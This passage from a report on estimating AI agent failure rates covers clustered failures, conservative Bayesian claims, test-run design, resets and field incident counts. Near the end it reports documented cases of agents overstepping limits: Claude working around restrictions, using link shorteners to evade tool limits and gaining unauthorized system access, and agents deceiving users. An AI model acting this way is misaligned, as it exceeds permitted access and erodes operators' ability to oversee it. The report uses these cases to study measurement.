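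The researchers then shuffled the tests. Every test had the same outcome as before, but the clustering disappeared. The developers had probably put similar tests next to each other, since the programs were not carrying damage from one test to the next. Customers also tend to send similar requests in succession, so an evaluator who shuffles a benchmark may remove a pattern that will return in use. Assuming independence barely changed the estimated average for Indent, from 18.0% to 17.8%. It mainly worsened predictions of what would happen after a failure.

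Records from self-driving cars give mixed evidence on whether failures cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed how often cars left autonomous mode during road tests in California between 2017 and 2019. The variance of the monthly counts around each company's trend was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but barely higher for Cruise and Zoox. Clustering could explain the excess, but so could changes in routes or in the fleet.

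### Demonstrating a very low failure rate

Aviation regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. It is difficult, however, to show that software meets the target.

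Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

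Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs responsible for most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to find.

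Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In such cases, Ashmore argues, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. But they say that doubts about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the answers is right, matter more as tests get longer.

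A claim of one failure in 10,000 is far more modest than the aviation target. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent trials without a failure would support it. But a customer who wants a 99% chance of completing 10,000 independent tasks without a failure needs a failure rate of about one in a million, which would take three million failure-free trials to support. Running that many trials may be practical for short tasks, but it requires a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one success in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms, and someone must check them all before concluding that there were no failures.

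These calculations also assume that the failure probability is constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes during a mission, the tester must estimate it separately for each moment of interest, each time starting the system in a random state typical of that moment. This is a serious obstacle to testing an agent with months of accumulated memory.

### What a customer can infer from a clean record

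A customer whose own deployment has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure has a different kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini analyse such records with Bayesian statistics, which combines a belief held in advance with the observed data. If the prior belief about the hazard is a gamma distribution, the chance of getting through $t$ more tasks after $t_0$ clean ones is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

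For an observer with practically no prior knowledge, this simplifies to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The system then has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. For a 99% chance that it gets through the next 10,000 tasks without a failure, the customer would need to have already seen it complete 990,000 without one.

A customer who knows how hazards vary between deployments can make a better estimate. With the gamma distribution of shape 0.1, completing the first 10,000 tasks without a failure lowers the chance of failure in the next 10,000 from 21% to 6%. If 1% of deployments carry all the risk, the same record lowers the chance from 1% to practically zero. If all deployments have the same known hazard, the chance stays at 63%, because the record adds no information.

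Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a short test can support a claim of very high reliability only for someone who already had strong reasons to believe it. In one of their examples, a tester who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially believe that figure from the start. A good record with earlier products provides some support. If a developer's previous $n$ systems all met a requirement, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, assuming the new system is comparable to the old ones.

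This approach requires a complete prior distribution, which few people can justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops conservative claims of this kind from an expert's stated confidence.

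Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an agent's failure probability is at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, it is exactly one in 10,000 if the expert is right, and the agent always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next task is then

$$0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times1\approx1\%.$$

Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the expert is wrong.

A clean record reduces this doubt, because a system that always fails could not have produced one. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent can *never* fail in some particular way, and has no idea of its failure probability $p$ otherwise. After $n$ clean tasks, the worst possible chance of a failure in the next $n$ is

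$$\max_y\frac{0.1\,y(1-y)}{0.9+0.1\,y}\approx2.6\%,\qquad y=(1-p)^n.$$

Before the clean record it was 10%, and an observer without prior knowledge would put it at 50% even afterwards.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini also recommend paying more attention to this "probability of perfection", which they consider useful for long-lived systems. A high probability of perfection seems easier to justify for an AI agent's permissions than for its text. An agent with read-only access to the accounts cannot delete an entry unless somebody misconfigured its access, but a language model that samples its output usually has some small chance of writing almost anything.

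Salako and Zhao (2023) apply conservative inference to test runs that may be correlated. They treat the chance of failure and the chance of failure right after another failure as separate unknowns. They find that each additional failure during testing significantly increases how much testing is needed to support a reliability claim.

### Failures that end a deployment

As with the delivery robot, a failure that ends a deployment or permanently destroys something, such as a customer's only backup, can happen only once. The expected number of failures in the three original cases would then be 0.63, 0.21 and 0.01, even though each case began with an average hazard of one in 10,000.

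The useful forecast is then the time to first failure. If $h_t$ is the hazard at task $t$, the chance of getting through $T$ tasks is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

With a constant hazard of one in 10,000 per task, a tenth of deployments fail by task 1,054. A customer who will accept only a 1% chance of an irreversible failure has to limit the deployment to about 100 tasks.

A clean record is much weaker evidence if damage builds up slowly. Suppose an agent's log grows until it fills the disk at task 6,000, and the agent then overwrites the backup to make room. A developer runs 10,000 test deployments of 1,000 tasks each and sees no failures in ten million tasks. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three in ten million tasks, but every deployment that reaches task 6,000 will fail there.

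The hazard may also rise gradually. If it grows in proportion to the number of tasks completed, and the chance of failure within 10,000 tasks is 63%, then only 1% of deployments fail in the first 1,000 tasks and 22% in the first 5,000. A customer who completes 5,000 tasks without a failure then has a 53% chance of one in the next 5,000. That chance would be 6% if each deployment's hazard were constant and hazards varied across deployments according to the gamma distribution, and the customer can't tell from the clean record alone which forecast is right.

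### One deployment and a fleet of copies

A developer running 1,000 deployments of 10,000 tasks each, with an average failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks, expects 1,000 failures. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of a bad deployment with about 100 failures. If bad deployments arise independently, the developer will see about ten, and close to 1,000 failures in total. But the 1% could instead be the chance that a hidden fault in the shared model affects every copy. The developer would then have a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing about 100,000. Each customer's risk and the expected total are the same in both cases.

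An average over time can also hide shared failures. Suppose the 1,000 deployments each handle 100 tasks a day for 100 days. The only failures occur on one day, when a supplier changes an interface and every task has a 1% chance of failing. The fleet's average failure rate over the 100 days is still about one in 10,000, and each customer has about a 63% chance of seeing a failure, the same as if tasks failed independently at that average rate throughout. But a support desk expecting ten failures a day would receive all of the roughly 1,000 failures on the same day.

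Correlation also limits how much a developer can learn from a large fleet. If the failure rates of any two copies have correlation $r$, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $M$ copies is

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 copies provide as much information about the average as 91 independent ones, and adding more copies can never provide more information than 100 independent ones would. Even an excellent record across many copies can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

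A customer might guard against failures by having a second system check the first. If each fails one task in 10,000 and they fail independently, both will fail on the same task once in 100 million. But some tasks are harder than others for every system. Suppose 1% of tasks are hard, each system fails 1% of those, and neither fails any others. Both then fail together on one task in a million, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent, even though neither influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, a second version improved reliability, but much less than it would have if failures were independent.

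Copies of the same model are likely to share even more weaknesses. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on one model tended strongly to fail together. They advise against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent. They also caution that most recent studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, so researchers can't yet estimate how often real deployments fail together.

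Using a different model should help, but different models can still share a weakness, as the tests by Kelly and colleagues showed. An older audit, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), found the same problem in commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. Competing systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than expected. When one of them improved, it did so mainly for people the others already classified correctly. A customer who replaces one of two systems with a more accurate one may therefore find that both still fail on nearly as many of the same tasks.

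## Planning long test runs and reading field records

Only a long run can reveal a hazard that begins late in a deployment, but one run of 10,000 tasks takes the same resources as a hundred runs of 100. Once customers are using the system, their records cover far more tasks than any test, but evaluators can calculate a failure rate from those records only if someone has recorded how much work the system did as well as its failures.

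### Many short runs or a few long ones

Suppose an evaluator makes $M$ runs of $L$ tasks each and reports the average failure rate. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the failure rate between runs, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of single outcomes within a run. If outcomes within a run are uncorrelated, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{ML}.$$

Longer runs reduce only the second term. With $\sigma_b=0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.09$, which roughly fits a system that fails 10% of its tasks, the same 10,000 tasks give very different standard errors:

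| Runs | Tasks per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

If failures cluster, the evaluator should multiply the second term by the autocorrelation time, provided that each run is much longer than a typical cluster.

Calculations like this come from generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the theory to leaderboards of AI agents, where the ranking might change with new tasks or different software around the model. Researchers can estimate the variation from each source, then project how reliable a larger test would be before paying for it. According to the paper's subtitle, more tasks won't always fix a leaderboard. They won't always make an estimated failure rate precise enough either, because adding tasks to the same ten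 runs can never bring the standard error below $0.05/\sqrt{10}\approx0.016$.

Starting a run also costs something, because somebody has to set up accounts, files and a simulated environment. If that costs as much as $c$ tasks, the most precise average for a given budget comes from runs of length

$$L^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If setting up a run takes the same resources as 100 tasks, this is only 60 tasks. An evaluator who cares only about precision will therefore usually choose short runs.

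But a hundred runs of 100 tasks can't show anything that begins after task 100. Long runs are also better for measuring change than the table suggests. If the evaluator compares the first and second halves of each run, lasting differences between runs cancel out. With ten runs of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of that comparison is 0.006, compared with 0.016 for the average.

The number of long runs matters most if only some deployments break down. If 5% of deployments get stuck between tasks 500 and 1,000, ten full-length runs have a 40% chance of including at least one that gets stuck. The evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance.

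It makes sense to start with the length of deployment the claim covers. The evaluator can then decide how common a late breakdown would have to be to matter, and budget for enough full-length runs to have a good chance of seeing one. The rest of the budget can go to short runs. If full-length runs are too expensive, the developer can limit the claim to the length the evaluator tested.

An evaluator can instead extrapolate from short runs. Mittal found that success fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so extrapolation would have been reasonable for those but misleading for the other eight. An evaluator with only short runs may not know whether a new agent will follow the pattern.

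Model rankings can also change with task length. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but ranked fourth on the longest (66.7%). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on the shortest tasks but 20 percentage points apart on the longest, so the short-task results would have been almost no help to a customer choosing between them for long jobs.

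### Trials that begin in the middle of a deployment

An evaluator can also test later conditions by saving a deployment's state during real or simulated use and starting trials from copies of that state. For an invoice agent, each copy would include the agent's memory, files, permissions and unfinished work, along with simulated outside services so that no test payment reaches a real supplier.

In the two-state system described earlier, trials started from a reset failed 0.1% of the time. If the evaluator instead starts trials from states saved at random points in long deployments, about one in eleven of those states will be bad, and the trials will fail 1.9% of the time overall, which is the long-run rate.

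Running two trials from each saved state shows how much the failure rate depends on the state. In this example, both trials fail for 0.36% of the saved states, about ten times as often as they would if every state had the same 1.9% failure rate. The evaluator can then look at what those states have in common.

The saved states have to be a fair sample. An evaluator who wants the failure rate per task should choose tasks at random from all the records and use the state just before each one. Choosing among deployments first would give too little weight to the long ones. Choosing only deployments that are still running would leave out those that failed badly enough for their owners to shut them down.

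OpenAI's 2026 replays of past ChatGPT conversations are a large-scale example of testing from a saved state, which here is the conversation up to that point. The largest errors came from imperfect simulation of the environment, and an agent with tools has much more environment to simulate than a chatbot does.

Saved states come from the past, so they can't include a condition that no deployment has reached yet, such as a disk that fills up at task 6,000. They also come from an earlier version of the system. If a new model writes worse notes than the old one, trials that begin with the old model's notes will overstate the new model's performance. The evaluator can let the new model continue for a few hundred tasks from each saved state, but that requires long runs again.

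Having many saved states can also give false confidence. A thousand states saved from ten deployments come from only ten histories, so $M$ in the variance formula is 10, no matter how many trials the evaluator starts from them.

### Which results to publish

An average over long runs hides how much individual runs differ. The evaluator should publish the result of every run and point out the worst, along with the number of runs, because more runs give more chances for a bad one. If failure rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the worst of ten runs will have a failure rate of about 18% on average, and the worst of a hundred about 23%.

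Test reports should also break down failures by position in the run, for example tasks 1 to 100, 101 to 500 and 501 to 1,000, and give the number of runs still going in each block. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the failure rate fell late in the test because the system learned or because the worst runs had already ended.

If a staff member restarts the agent whenever it gets stuck during a test, the results describe the agent and that person together. A customer with no one watching the agent will get worse results. The evaluator should therefore report how often someone reset or corrected the agent, what prompted each intervention, and what each reset cleared.

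Severe failures need separate treatment. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}],$$

with a severity of 0.25 for minor violations and 1 for the worst. This still mixes frequency with harm. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a major violation in 1% both score 0.99, so a customer needs both factors and not just their product.

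### What regular resets do

An operator can also make the deployment more like the test by resetting the system after every 50 tasks. If the reset clears everything that affects failures, the deployment becomes a series of independent 50-task runs. Its long-run failure rate is the average of $p_1$ to $p_{50}$, which the evaluator can estimate with test runs of 50 tasks.

For the two-state system, this average is 0.5%. Over 10,000 tasks, a deployment with resets has about 51 failures and one without has about 189. Shorter intervals between resets bring the failure rate closer to the 0.1% from single-task trials. With a reset every ten tasks, it would be 0.19%.

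But the reset also erases anything useful the system has learned. The earlier agent, which fails only once on each of 20 unusual kinds of invoice, would have at most 20 failures in 10,000 tasks without resets, but about 195 if the operator wiped its memory every 50 tasks. The operator can find out whether resets do more good than harm by running some deployments with them and some without.

A partial reset, such as clearing the conversation but keeping notes that a person has checked, may work better than a full reset or none. Resetting the agent will not recall a sent email or cancel an order that has already shipped.

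For single long tasks, Khanal and colleagues suggest splitting the work and restarting the agent at each boundary. The restart alone may not help much. If GLM-4.5 Air had to complete eight short pieces with a 94.9% chance of success on each, it would complete all eight 66% of the time, no better than its result on the longest tasks. Most of the gain in this example comes from checking the pieces. If someone could detect every failed piece and let the agent retry it once, the figure would be about 98%, assuming the two attempts are independent.

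### Counting failures in use

After release, an operator can observe the deployments themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend treating failures as *recurrent events*, because a system can fail, recover and fail again. The record is then a count of failures, $N(t)$, that grows with use. This count is divided by exposure, such as miles for a car, or task-hours or tool calls for an agent. They also recommend recording, for each event, the version of the model, the tools, the memory policy and the severity.

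Their main example is the Californian road tests mentioned earlier, in which self-driving cars left autonomous mode 479 times in two years. Testers call each such event a *disengagement*. For company $m$ in month $t$, the model is

$$N_{mt}\sim\text{Poisson}\left(e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}\,x_{mt}\right),$$

where $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles driven. A negative $\beta_m$ means that disengagements per mile are falling.

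The Poisson distribution assumes that events occur independently at the modelled rate. When monthly counts vary more than that, statisticians call them *overdispersed*. Pan and colleagues measure the excess with a factor $\phi$, which is 1 for independent events, and multiply each standard error by $\sqrt\phi$. The intervals in the last column follow from these wider standard errors:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
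|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with Zoox's 98,000. Its rate seemed to be falling until Pan and colleagues allowed for an overdispersion factor of 2.03, which raised the standard error of $\beta$ from 0.011 to 0.016. They conclude that Cruise and Pony AI showed measurable improvement, and that the honest response for Waymo was to keep monitoring and not report progress.

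The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI is in disengagement rates, which don't directly measure safety. Disengagements include a test driver's decision to take over, but not dangerous driving without a takeover. Easier routes could also lower the rate. Pan and colleagues combine data from all of a company's cars, so their model can't show whether a few cars caused most of the disengagements.

An operator who waits two years to fit a trend will find out about a fault too late. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend sequential tests, which check for a change as results come in. One common test uses a running score. Suppose an agent normally fails one task in 1,000 and the operator wants to know if that rate doubles. Each failure adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the score, each task subtracts 0.001, and the score never drops below zero. If the operator investigates whenever the score reaches 4, detecting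 a doubling takes about 8,400 tasks on average, and false alarms occur about once in 207,000 tasks. Lowering the threshold to 3 shortens the delay to about 5,900 tasks but increases false alarms to about one in 69,000 tasks.

These figures assume that failures are independent. Six failures in quick succession are enough to push the score past 4, so a system whose failures come in bursts will set off many more false alarms. The operator can choose a threshold by running the test on the system's own past records.

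Pan and colleagues also treat evidence as temporary. When a developer changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the documents the system searches, the old results may no longer apply, and someone has to retest the affected parts. If the old version completed 30,000 tasks without a failure and the new one has completed 3,000, the rule of three supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the new version's failure rate. The old version's limit of 0.01% carries over only if there is good reason to think the change made no difference.

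This rule is hard to apply to an agent that rewrites its own memory every day. For systems that improve themselves, Pan and colleagues propose testing every lasting update as if it were a repair and asking a person to confirm the important ones. That seems workable for a few updates a month but not for hundreds of saved notes. With that many notes, it may be more practical to use many long runs to test the agent's rules for saving and deleting them.

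### A fleet average and a shared fault

Waymo publishes its crashes and its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77, which makes its own rate 82% lower.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American institute funded by car insurers, also found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because some were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't crashes. No other major robotaxi company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders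 can't do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors.

The 82% reduction is an average over a fleet. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers crash far more often in San Francisco. It also varies by type of crash, from 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear ones. The human benchmark excludes freeways.

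On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had already stopped its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

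Waymo says that nobody was hurt at the Route 101 closure and no car hit anything, so a thousand such entries would leave the 82% unchanged. The figure and the ban are compatible because they concern different events.

Three cars making the same mistake in the same place also suggest a shared fault. If one layout of cones confuses the software, every car that reaches it may drive into the closure, so the three entries count as little more than one independent observation. Miles are a poor measure of exposure here, since most miles contain no closure. To find out whether a fix has worked, Waymo would have to compare the share of encountered closures that its cars entered before the fix with the share they entered after it.

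### Incident lists without a denominator

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework, which OpenAI released in September. Four more cases followed in October. OpenAI rated two of them as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

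These 19 cases can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how much the agents were used. Nineteen cases in a million agent tasks would be a rate of about two in 100,000, while 19 in ten billion would be about two in a billion. A rising count could reflect worse agents, more use or a greater willingness to publish, and the new framework makes greater willingness to publish likely. Because some cases are discovered late, the most recent months will also tend to look better than they were.

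The same applies to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. These cases help in deciding what to test, but the share involving deception may be very different among all incidents, because dramatic cases are more likely to be published. Pan and colleagues likewise use incident reports to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can tell whether an incident came from a flaw in the system or from something else, such as a malicious instruction on a web page.

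*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes examples of four kinds of action by Anthropic's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Such examples show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

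A separate report from the month before, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), does give numbers for a search. It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

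Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included other kinds of work, and many of those transcripts gave the model no chance to reach a real system. All four cases came from tests that one outside partner built, in which a configuration error connected the model to the open internet. For a company planning similar tests, the most useful denominator would be the number of runs with that error, though the four cases would still share one cause.
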